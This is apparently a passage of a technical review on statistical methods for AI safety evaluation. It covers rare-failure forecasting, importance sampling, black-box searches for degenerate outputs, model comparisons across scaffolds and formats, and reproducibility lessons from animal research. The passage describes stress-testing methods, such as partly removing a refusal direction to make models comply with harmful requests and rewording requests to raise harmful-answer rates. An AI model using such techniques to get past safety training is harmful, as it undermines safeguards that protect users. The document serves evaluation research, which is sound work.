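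An evaluation may be too small to include a rare kind of query, even when its queries come from the same source as those in deployment. Suppose one query in 10,000 asks for the answer in an unusual format, and the model fails half the time on such queries. An evaluation with 1,000 queries has about a 10 percent chance of including one, while a deployment with 100,000 queries will include about ten.

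Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecasts were too low for all eleven language models they tested on real user prompts marked as toxic. The risk they measured was the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). They chose this example to illustrate a large error, but it extrapolated less than tenfold, much less than in most of Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

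They trace the errors to three causes. The first is chance variation in which queries the evaluation includes, which usually makes a forecast based on ten scores slightly too high. The second is a tail that curves instead of following a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third is a rare, risky kind of query missing from the evaluation, which makes the forecast too low. A better formula cannot remove this last error if the model's behaviour on common queries carries little information about its behaviour on the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model until its riskiest queries follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk.

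Mixing different groups of queries can make the forecast wrong even if the evaluation includes every group, because only the ten highest scores affect the line. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 role-play requests, all with an elicitation probability close to 0.1 percent, and 1,000 plain requests. Among the plain requests, one in 100 has a probability above 0.001 percent, and the highest is about 0.03 percent. The ten highest scores all come from role-play requests, so the forecast barely rises above 0.1 percent however large the deployment. But the highest probability among plain requests grows much faster with the number of requests, and a line fitted to them alone would give about 2 percent for the worst of 100,000.

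A tester can avoid this by fitting a separate line to each group that might behave differently. Each line is then fitted to fewer queries, which makes it less accurate. With a fixed budget, a tester who adds more kinds of queries is less likely to leave out the dangerous kind but gets a less accurate forecast for each kind.

### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling makes the failure common and then corrects for having done so. For a given query, let p(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure probability is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible answers. Now suppose that an altered version of the model gives answer x with probability q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

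P = Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The expression on the right is the average of [p(x)/q(x)]h(x) over answers from the altered model. A tester can therefore draw k answers from the altered model and estimate P as

(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Each answer is weighted by the ratio p(x)/q(x), just as each group's result is weighted by the group's share of conditions when a tester has sampled some groups more heavily than others. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every failing answer that the original can.

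Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives it half the time. Each such answer has a weight of 0.0002. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful, so the estimated rate for the original model is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 4.5 percent of that figure. If the tester drew 500 answers from the original model instead, there would be a 95 percent chance that none were harmful, and an equally precise estimate would take about five million answers.

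In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied this to five open models and 313 harmful requests. To build the altered model, they took the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. This gave them a direction associated with refusal, and partly removing it made the model comply more often. They also blended the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, and switched to the original model after the first part of an answer. Both steps keep the two models similar, which stops the weights from varying too much.

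The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples per request but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Reportedly, 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The gain is far smaller than in the example because real harmful answers take many forms with very different weights.

The check is weak for the rarest failures. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 10,000 direct samples, and Angell and colleagues left out requests for which no harmful answer appeared. If exactly one appeared, the 95 percent interval for its probability would run from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. Some of their estimates are much lower, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, and 10,000 direct samples can't confirm them.

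Errors by the judge model also limit how low an estimate can go. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the estimate will be about 1 in 1,000 even for a model that never fails. Importance sampling doesn't remove this error, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, rightly or wrongly.

### Unstable weights and missing kinds of failure

An altered model may make one kind of failure more common but not another. Suppose the original model in the example also gives a second harmful answer 3 times in 10,000, so the true failure probability is 4 in 10,000. The altered model gives this second answer only once in 10,000 attempts, so its weight is 3. The second answer won't appear in 95 percent of tests with 500 samples, and the estimate will be about 1 in 10,000. In most of the other tests it will appear once, which adds 3/500 and raises the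 estimate to about 61 in 10,000. Although the estimates are correct on average, almost every one is wrong by a factor of four or more.

If the altered model never gives the second answer, the estimate is always too low. Checking the weights doesn't help, because in both cases a tester who hasn't seen the second answer sees only stable, nearly equal weights.

Long answers make the weights less stable because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the original model is 5 percent more likely than the altered one to produce each of 200 tokens, the weight of the whole answer is about 17,000.

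Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, also point out that testers who use examples of a failure to build or tune the altered model have to find those examples first, which is hard if the failure is very rare. Their method adjusts the model's weights (its internal parameters) with a training signal that rises as the model gets closer to failing, even when no failure has occurred. During training, the method holds the altered model closer to the original whenever the importance weights become too uneven.

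The method was tested on more than 300 events with independently established probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion. For one type of event with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including training. With GPT-2 and 128 samples per estimate, the error for events rarer than 1 in 10 million was at most about 1.2 orders of magnitude in 95 percent of runs. But GPT-2 has only about 120 million parameters, and the larger of the two models tested has 2.6 billion, so these results don't show that the method works on the much larger models that companies deploy.

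Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, not an altered one, and periodically shift sampling towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the failure.

The choice between methods also depends on which errors matter most. Some methods estimate exactly zero when they find no failure, which makes the error infinite on a logarithmic scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a score that stays finite in this case and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. In the paper's experiments on small models, its own method often did best when both errors were penalised equally, while methods that tend to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalised more. A safety tester would usually have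 reason to prefer a score that penalises underestimates more.

### Precise estimates for single queries

Importance sampling of answers estimates the failure rate for one query, but a slightly different query can have a very different rate. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok 3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. The rewordings generally kept the meaning of the original and used no tricks to get past the models' safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was below 1 in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the riskiest rewording.

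The highest of 25 risk estimates could be high by chance, so they checked by directly sampling 100 answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 100 requests. At least one answer was harmful for 11 percent of the requests in their original wording and for 61 percent in their riskiest rewording. A tester who used the whole budget to estimate the risk of the original wording very precisely would have missed most of this risk.

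Many single-query estimates together can describe a population of queries. If F(t) is the share of queries with a failure probability of at most t, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds t is

1 − F(t)ⁿ

Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30 percent of their rewordings and found that this formula reliably approximated the risk in the other 70 percent. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request had some in each part, and the experiment tested new wordings of the same requests, not new requests. They also used the observed shares without extending the tail, so their formula assigns zero probability to a query riskier than any in the evaluation. The line used by Jones and colleagues could extend the tail, and Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates as its input in place of the fixed sentences.

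### Rare failures in models that outsiders can only query

Outside testers often have no access to a model's internals or token probabilities. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe a method called RARETRAP that needs only prompts and responses. It looks for prompts that produce extremely long or repetitive responses, which waste computing power. The search has four steps:

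1. The software draws 200 random numbers and turns them into a prompt of 40 tokens. A small "surrogate" model's numerical representation of its vocabulary determines which tokens come up.
2. It sends 1,000 such prompts to the model under test and ranks the responses, for example by length.
3. It keeps the top tenth and makes small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts. It accepts a change only if the response is still at least as long as the shortest one it kept, and continues until it has 1,000 prompts again.
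4. It repeats the third step until at least a tenth of the responses reach the target length.

Each round of selection multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cut-off rose from 878 to 1,719 and then 8,118 tokens, after which 33.5 percent of responses reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimate is 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000. The test took 3,700 runs, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only about one response of that length.

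This approach corrects for the search, unlike the searches for varied failures described earlier, because the original probability of each set of random numbers is known. It needs a measure of severity that rises gradually. Response length works well because the software can select 2,000-token responses on the way to 20,000-token ones. For a failure that either happens or doesn't, such as an agent deleting a database, the tester would first have to find a measure of how close the agent came to it.

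Eshra and colleagues compared their estimates with direct sampling in four cases. In each case, they ran the method five times, and the average estimate fell within the 95 percent interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these cases cover. As few as 200 runs were enough, as their summary mentions, but only when at least a tenth of random prompts led to the failure. For rarer failures, the method took between 1,900 and 3,700 runs in the main experiments.

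The choice of surrogate changed the estimates by up to a factor of 100. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated probability of an extremely repetitive response was 5 percent with one surrogate and 0.09 percent with another. Prompt length can also matter, as one estimate for Qwen3-14B rose from 0.04 to 1.2 percent when the prompts grew from 40 to 80 tokens. The prompts are also unlike ordinary requests, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models on the same artificial prompts, not as estimates of how often users will see the failure.

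## What varied conditions do for generalisation and for comparing models

A ranking of models on artificial prompts applies to real users only if the models behave similarly in both settings. A test that finds no failures has the same limitation. Suppose a model always fails in one group of conditions, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the conditions in a test but 99 percent of those in actual use. A test with 1,000 trials will show no failures about 90 percent of the time, but the model will fail almost every user. As Kaur points out, we therefore can't infer anything about actual use from a test without failures unless something links the two sets of conditions.

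### Links between a test and actual use

One possible link is a limit on how much more common a condition can be in use than in the test. Let Q(x) be the share of condition x in the test, P(x) its share in use, and r(x) the failure rate in that condition. If P(x) is never more than c times Q(x), then

Σ P(x)r(x) ≤ c × Σ Q(x)r(x)

The left sum is the failure rate in use, and the right sum is the failure rate under test conditions. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the failure rate under test conditions is below 0.1 percent by the rule of three. If c is 8, the failure rate in use is then below 0.8 percent.

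Varying the test conditions helps by reducing c. Suppose use consists of 20 groups of conditions, the largest of which accounts for 40 percent of conversations. A test that gives every group 5 percent of the trials has a c of 8, provided that the conditions within each group appear in the same proportions in the test as in use. If the test covers only the largest group, c is infinite because the other groups never appear, and the 3,000 clean trials provide no evidence about the remaining 60 percent of conversations.

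Leaving conditions out is therefore worse than giving them the wrong weight. Omitting conditions that make up only 2 percent of use raises the upper limit on the failure rate by 2 percentage points, which is 20 times the limit that the 3,000 trials established for the tested conditions.

Kaur compared two adversarial benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 based on their words and 0.19 based on their embeddings, while the average similarity between benchmark prompts and user queries was 0.057 and 0.055. On a different measure, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries, so combining them adds variety without necessarily bringing a test closer to ordinary use.

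This comparison covers only ordinary use, but deployed models also face deliberate attacks. A benchmark of harmful requests could differ greatly from everyday conversation and still resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and she considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

Similar text also doesn't guarantee similar failure rates. The prompts about boredom on a fishing trip and on a road trip are almost the same, but only the first made the model trained on fish recipes misbehave. A tester therefore can't calculate either c or the risk in an untested condition from how similar the texts are.

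### The parts of a score

To see how conditions affect a comparison between models, it helps to split each score into five parts:

score = overall average + model + condition + model-by-condition interaction + residual

Suppose model A fails 10 percent of the time in one condition and 4 percent in another, while model B fails 16 percent and 6 percent of the time. The overall average is 9 percent. Model A averages 2 points below that and model B 2 points above. The first condition averages 4 points above it and the second 4 points below. Adding these effects to the overall average would give model A a failure rate of 11 percent in the first condition, but its actual rate is 10 percent, so the interaction there is −1 point. Because of the interaction, B fails 6 points more often than A in the first condition but only 2 points more often in the second. The residual is the chance variation between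 trials under the same condition.

If both models face the same conditions, subtracting one score from the other removes any effect the conditions have on both models equally, but not the interaction, which is the extent to which conditions affect the two models differently. Whether the interaction counts as error depends on what the tester wants to know. A company choosing a model for one customer-service tool, with a known system prompt and tools, only needs the difference between the models in that setting. Statisticians call such conditions fixed. A regulator who asks which model is safer in general has to treat the conditions as random, meaning that they are a sample from a larger population and another sample might have given a different answer.

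Let τ be the standard deviation of the difference between the models from one condition to another, and let s² be the variance of a single trial's result within a condition. If both models run m trials in each of k random conditions, the variance of their average difference is

τ²/k + 2s²/(km)

The first term disappears when the conditions are fixed. When they are random, the tester needs more conditions to reduce it, because more trials per condition reduce only the second term.

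### Comparisons in one condition and in several

Suppose one model fails 2 percentage points more often than another on average, and the difference varies between conditions with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the differences follow a bell curve, the worse model will look better in 31 percent of tests that use one random condition, however many trials each test includes. Averaging over four conditions reduces this to 16 percent, and averaging over sixteen reduces it to 2 percent.

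A test in a single condition would not reveal this. With failure rates around 10 percent, 10,000 trials per model give a standard error of 0.4 points for the difference in that condition, but 4 points when the result is used to estimate the difference across all conditions. The tester would find a statistically significant difference in the right direction 61 percent of the time and in the wrong direction 24 percent of the time. Spreading the same 10,000 trials over 16 conditions would reduce the 4-point standard error to 1.1 points, and the result would favour the wrong model only about 3 percent of the time.

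The tester doesn't have to know τ in advance, because the standard error of the average difference between the models can be estimated from the results. It is the standard deviation of the differences in each condition, divided by the square root of k. This estimate is impossible with one condition and unreliable with a few. With four conditions, the average difference has to be more than 3.2 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, compared with about 2 when there are many. In this example, the worse model would rarely come out ahead with sixteen conditions, but the result would be significant only about half the time. Reaching 80 percent power takes about 34 conditions.

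A tester also needs repeated trials to measure how much the models' difference really changes between conditions, because the observed differences vary partly by chance. Their variance is τ² + 2s²/m, so the tester has to estimate the second term, which is the part due to chance, and subtract it. Wang tested how much such a correction matters on 500 mathematics problems with five answers each. Without it, the variance estimates had a relative error of about 70 percent, even in simulations with 2,000 problems.

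### Why both models should face the same conditions

The common objection that varied conditions add noise to a comparison is mostly true of tests in which each model faces different ones. Suppose each model's failure rate varies between conditions with a standard deviation of 10 points, but the two rates rise and fall together, so that the difference varies by only 4 points. With 16 shared conditions and many trials in each, the standard error of the difference is 1 point. With 16 separate conditions for each model, it is

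√[(10² + 10²)/16] ≈ 3.5 points

and the test favours the wrong model 29 percent of the time. To match the precision of the shared design, the tester would need 200 conditions per model.

The analysis also has to pair the results, by subtracting one model's score from the other's in each condition before averaging. Miller shows that, for two models answering the same n questions, this reduces the variance of the difference by

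2 Cov(x_A, x_B)/n

where x_A and x_B are the models' expected scores on a question and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if they tend to find the same questions hard. When the scores vary equally and contain no randomness from sampling, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one-third, which appears to be a slip, because his formula gives one-half.) If two developers publish only their own average scores and standard errors, readers cannot do this calculation, even if both developers used the same questions. Miller therefore recommends publishing the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores.

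Wang calculated what these choices mean for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, the smallest significant differences are approximately as follows:

| Analysis | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
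| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2–4 points |

Wang found that the variance of a paired difference was typically close to p(1 − p) across many pairs of models, where p is one model's accuracy. An unpaired test of two similar models has twice that variance, so pairing halves the number of questions needed. All of Wang's data come from tests of whether answers are correct, and he leaves open whether the findings apply to other kinds of test.

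Wang mentions that the format of the prompt also adds noise, which testers can measure by changing the format and drawing new answers. Averaging over many answers to a single format doesn't remove this noise. If all 164 problems use the same template, any advantage it gives one model will remain in the result however many questions or answers the tester adds. Giving both models the same set of several templates turns this hidden bias into variation that the tester can measure and average out.

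### Trials needed to compare rare failures

Suppose two models fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the tester runs n independent trials with each. The number needed per model is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the power. For a drop from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, this gives Kaur's figure of 3,679 trials per model, with 80 percent power and a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. A two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, needs 4,670. None of the eight public test suites she reviewed had 80 percent power for this comparison, and the largest, with 2,100 prompts, had 59.3 percent. For a drop from 8 to 4 percent, half of them had enough. By the same formula, detecting a drop from 0.1 to 0.05 percent would take about 37,000 trials per model.

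Varying the conditions does not necessarily raise these numbers. With one trial per condition, the variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p) however much the failure rate differs between conditions, so testing the average difference over the population of conditions still requires 3,679 trials. The requirement rises when each model is tested on its own set of conditions, with repeated trials in each. With 25 trials per condition and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, which raises the requirement to about 12,500. If the models are tested on the same conditions, pairing their results removes the part of this increase that comes from conditions being hard for both.

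Pairing reduces variance much less when failures are rare and each condition gets one trial. In Kaur's example, with an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1, the reduction is less than a tenth even if the two models' failure rates are perfectly correlated across conditions. This is because most of the variation comes from chance within each condition, which is independent for the two models.

Detecting a difference between two models takes fewer trials in conditions where both fail more often. A drop in the failure rate from 20 to 10 percent can be detected with only about 155 trials per model. But the model that fails less often under provocation may not fail less often in use. When Williams and colleagues used challenging prompts to predict which of two successive models did better in use, they were right only about half the time. More trials on those prompts would have made the estimates more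 precise without correcting the wrong predictions.

### Six models under four scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured the interaction between models and conditions in 60,112 scored evaluations. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. They answered questions from four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

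Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into several steps. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons and can use simple tools before answering. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results.

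Averaged over models and benchmarks, 75.9 percent of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1 percent for ReAct, 75.0 percent for multi-agent and 68.6 percent for map-reduce. The averages hide much larger changes. Map-reduce lowered the score on truthfulness by 19.3 points but raised the score on refusals by 8.4. On sycophancy it changed the average by only 0.4 points, because the models moved in opposite directions. The next table gives the percentage of answers that did not simply agree with the user:

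| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro is missing because an older version of Gemini had answered the sycophancy questions by mistake. On the same questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. This cut Opus's lead over Llama 4 from 38 points, when both answered directly, to 2.4.

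Opus led GPT-5.2 by about 5 to 7 points in the first three columns and trailed it by 13.6 in the last. Its average lead across the four is 0.8 points. If the four scaffolds were a random sample of all scaffolds, that lead would have a standard error of about 5 points. The results clearly show which model is less sycophantic under map-reduce, but not which is less sycophantic in general.

Gringras attributes part of the map-reduce effect to the question format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually removed the answer options from the partial questions. In a follow-up on bias and truthfulness, restoring the options recovered 40 to 91 percent of the loss for four models but none for Llama 4.

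A separate experiment, with five models and 4,400 evaluations, compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Models scored higher on the open-ended versions by 4.8 points for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy, where a higher score means less sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in multiple-choice form, with 57.1 percent against 42.1 for Opus, but Opus was the least sycophantic in open-ended form, with 75.0 percent against 60.0 for GPT-5.2. The differences between the two versions are not purely due to format, because software read the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones.

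The main experiment also shows the benefit of pairing when comparing scaffolds. ReAct lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. If the two sets of answers were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from −1.7 to +0.2, which includes zero. A paired analysis, which accounts for both sets answering the same questions, narrows the interval to between −1.2 and −0.2.

### How far an average score can be trusted

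Gringras also calculated how much of the variation in the results comes from each source:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model-by-benchmark interaction | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold-by-benchmark interaction | 1.5% |
| Model-by-scaffold interaction | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Residual | 77.6% |

The choice of benchmark explains about 33 times as much variance as the choice of scaffold, but this ratio matters little for comparing models. All models faced the same benchmarks, apart from Gemini's missing data, so most of the benchmark effect cancels out in a comparison. Much of that effect also comes from differences in how the benchmarks define a safe answer. The scaffold's own share is small partly because opposite changes in different models cancel in the average and appear as interactions instead. The residual variance is large because each result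 is either safe or unsafe and individual questions differ in difficulty.

The relevant figures for comparing models are 1.5 percent for consistent differences between them and 2.4 percent for differences that depend on the benchmark or the scaffold. A further 0.8 percent, which the table includes in the residual, depends on the combination of model, scaffold and benchmark. Together, these interactions total 3.2 percent, about twice as much as the consistent differences.

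The generalisability coefficient combines these parts into one measure of reliability:

G = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance)

The error variance includes the interactions, divided by the number of conditions the tester averages over. G is 1 if a new set of conditions would give the models the same relative scores, and 0 if the scores are no help in predicting how the models would compare under other conditions. Gringras treated both scaffolds and benchmarks as random to assess whether a model would keep its position if they changed.

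G was 0.251, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.879. The estimated variance between models corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6 points in their true average scores, so a G of 0.251 implies measurement errors with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If the true scores and the errors both follow a bell curve, the model with the better measured average would be the safer of two randomly chosen models about 67 percent of the time. That figure would be 50 percent at the bottom of the interval and 89 percent at the top. Gringras projects that using 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise G to 0.51, which corresponds to about 75 percent.

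The interval is so wide mainly because the calculation uses only five models, without Gemini. The estimate also changes greatly with the data and method used. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with all six models and a different method of estimation, and 0 with the records that Gringras later excluded. Gringras concludes that a single average score should not be the basis for deciding whether to deploy a model. This is reasonable because nobody knows whether the average is reliable, but the data don't show that it is unreliable.

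The experiment looks far more precise if the conditions are fixed. Map-reduce caused an average drop of 7.3 points, with a 95 percent interval of 6.4 to 8.1. Gringras calculated this interval by resampling questions while keeping the same models and benchmarks, so it applies only to this mix of tests. A mix with more questions about refusals and fewer about truthfulness would give a smaller drop, or even an increase.

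The study provides limited evidence about rare failures because unsafe answers were common and the benchmarks measure everyday problems such as bias, not catastrophic ones. Another limitation is that Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving Opus out reduced the map-reduce effect from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

### More formats or more repeats

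Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used a smaller experiment to separate the effect of the model from that of the question format more directly. The experiment tested what language models appear to prefer, for example about being shut down or keeping their memory between conversations. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether such preferences are coherent, but they used different models, outcomes and prompts, so nobody could tell which difference caused the disagreement.

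Hung asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes in five formats, five times each. One format asked the model to choose between two outcomes, another asked it to predict its own choice, and a third asked at what rate it would trade one outcome for another. The other two increased an option's drawbacks step by step, in numbers or in words, until the model stopped choosing it. Three models gave too many unusable answers, so the main results cover the other five.

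87.6 percent of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the format, and the other 12.4 percent was common to all formats. If some formats were less precise than others, part of the variance could appear to depend on the format even if they all measured the same thing. Hung simulated this 200 times, and the share that appeared to depend on the format was at most 44.2 percent.

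From the measured variances, Hung calculated the generalisability coefficient for other numbers of formats and repeats. Three of these designs use ten runs in total:

| Formats × repeats | Generalisability coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1 × 10 | 0.109 |
| 2 × 5 | 0.176 |
| 10 × 1 | 0.347 |

Running ten formats once each is about three times as reliable as running one format ten times. More repeats of a single format could never raise the coefficient above 0.124, because they don't reduce the variance from the interaction between model and format. With five repeats per format, a coefficient of 0.8 would require about 38 formats.

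These projections assume that new formats would differ from one another as much as the first five did, but those five were not equally different. Averaged over the models, the results from choosing between outcomes and from predicting that choice correlated at 0.99, so the two were practically one format. The two formats with rising costs correlated at 0.86, while choosing and the version with costs in words correlated at −0.29. Hung notes that a mistakenly reversed scale in that version could explain the negative value, and recommends checking the version's wording before treating the disagreement as real.

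Reliability also depended on what the models were asked about. The coefficient was 0.894, with five formats and five repeats, for whether a model would rather keep or lose human oversight. It was zero for four other outcomes, including deletion of a model's weights and loss of its memory, so the experiment found no difference between models on those outcomes that held across formats.

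## Animal experiments that compared standardised and varied designs

Animal researchers have argued for more than two decades about whether a comparison made under one set of laboratory conditions holds under others. A typical experiment compares two strains of mice, or treated and untreated rats, much as an evaluation compares two models. The laboratory's food, lighting, cages and staff can change the difference between the strains, which is equivalent to a model-by-condition interaction. Several teams have run the same experiment repeatedly under both a standardised and a varied design and counted how often the results agreed.

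The debate began with an experiment that Crabbe and colleagues published in 1999. Three laboratories ran the same six behavioural tests on eight strains of mice, with rigorously standardised housing and protocols. The results still differed greatly between laboratories, and for some tests they were contradictory.

### The standardisation fallacy

Standardisation makes real effects easier to detect because mice of the same strain, age and upbringing behave more alike. If it halves the standard deviation between animals, an experiment needs only a quarter as many animals for the same precision, and using fewer animals is also better ethically. Karp (2018), in *Reproducible preclinical research*, writes that standardisation also supports reproducibility when researchers define the environment precisely.

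In 2000, Hanno Würbel put forward the opposing argument, known as the standardisation fallacy. Laboratories can't be made identical, because each has its own building, noise, microbes and staff. Making the animals within each laboratory more alike gives a more precise result, but that result may hold only there. Richter, Garner and colleagues (2011) argue in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* that perfect standardisation would turn an experiment into a study of a single case. Thirty identical mice would be like thirty repeats of a prompt that always gets the same answer.

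Suppose a treatment's effect varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and one laboratory measures it with a standard error of 10 points. That laboratory's 95 percent confidence interval will contain the average effect across laboratories only about 62 percent of the time. If the laboratory uses four times as many animals, the standard error falls to 5 points and the chance of containing the average falls to about 37 percent, because the interval narrows around the effect in that laboratory.

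The evidence is mixed on whether shared protocols reduce the differences between laboratories. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* (Mundinger, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of drug effects in mice in which shared protocols substantially reduced these differences, and an analysis of ecological experiments in which similar methods did not consistently do so. In the paper's own experiments, three laboratories followed shared protocols to study sawflies, grasshoppers and flour beetles. In 10 of 12 cases, a laboratory's result matched the pooled result on whether there was a significant effect, and in 7 of the 12 it also got the size of the effect right.

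Those figures overstate how well the results replicated, because three of the 12 cases come from the grasshopper experiment, in which no laboratory found an effect. Without those three, the counts are 7 of 9 and 4 of 9. Although the laboratories agreed with one another about the grasshoppers, they failed to replicate an earlier study, which had found that the insects preferred backgrounds of their own colour.

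### Simple variation in six laboratories

The first direct tests of varied designs looked promising. In *Systematic variation improves reproducibility of animal experiments* (Richter, Garner and Auer, 2010), varying just two factors made the results of four replicate experiments agree almost perfectly. *Does systematic variation improve the reproducibility of animal experiments?* (Jonker, Guenther and Engqvist, 2013), a letter to the same journal, questioned this claim. The journal also published a reanalysis of the data.

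The 2011 study was a harder test because it involved six laboratories in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Each laboratory tested 64 female mice, half from the C57BL/6 strain and half from the DBA/2 strain, and compared the strains on 29 measures of activity, anxiety and exploration. In the standardised half, all mice were 12 weeks old and had nesting material in their cages. In the varied half, they were 8 or 16 weeks old and had either a shelter or a climbing structure.

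Both designs produced large disagreements between laboratories. In the standardised half, DBA/2 mice stretched forward to investigate a raised maze more often than C57BL/6 mice in Giessen, but less often in Munich. In the varied half, DBA/2 mice explored a new object for longer than C57BL/6 mice in Giessen, but for less time in Zürich.

Richter and colleagues measured consistency with an F-ratio, which compares how much the strain difference varies between laboratories with how much it would vary by chance, given the spread among mice within each laboratory. Perfect consistency gives a ratio of about 1. The published ratios average 6.3 for the standardised design and 4.8 for the varied one. This improvement was barely significant (p = 0.049), and it was not significant (p = 0.076) once the analysis allowed for cage position in the rack. The evidence is weaker still because the 29 measures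 come from the same mice and overlap heavily. For example, two of them are the time spent within a smaller and a larger circle around the same object.

The F-ratio can also fall without the laboratories' results moving closer together. Mixing ages makes the mice within a laboratory more varied, which raises the chance variation in the denominator and lowers the ratio even if the strain differences vary as much between laboratories as before. A more realistic margin of error is still useful, because it makes a laboratory less likely to report a local peculiarity as a firm finding. In the graphs, the strain differences were only somewhat more consistent between laboratories under the varied design.

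### One laboratory or several

Researchers can also vary the laboratory by dividing the same number of animals among several sites. Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, simulated this with data from published studies. They began with 50 studies of whether cooling rats and mice after a stroke reduces the volume of damaged brain tissue. Cooling reduced it by 47.8 percent on average, which they treated as the true effect.

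To simulate an experiment in one laboratory, they picked one of the 50 studies at random. They then generated results for 12 treated and 12 untreated animals, using the averages and spreads which that study had reported. For an experiment in several laboratories, they picked two, three or four studies and divided the same 24 animals among them. Repeating this 100,000 times gave the following results:

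| Number of laboratories | Interval contains the true effect | No significant effect found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 83% | 13% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |

A 95 percent interval should contain the true effect 95 percent of the time, so even four laboratories fell short. Most of the gain came from adding a second laboratory. Larger experiments in a single laboratory did worse by this measure, as the standardisation fallacy predicts. Voelkl and colleagues repeated the simulation for 12 other treatments of stroke, heart attack and breast cancer, 440 studies in all, and in every case adding laboratories made the intervals more reliable.

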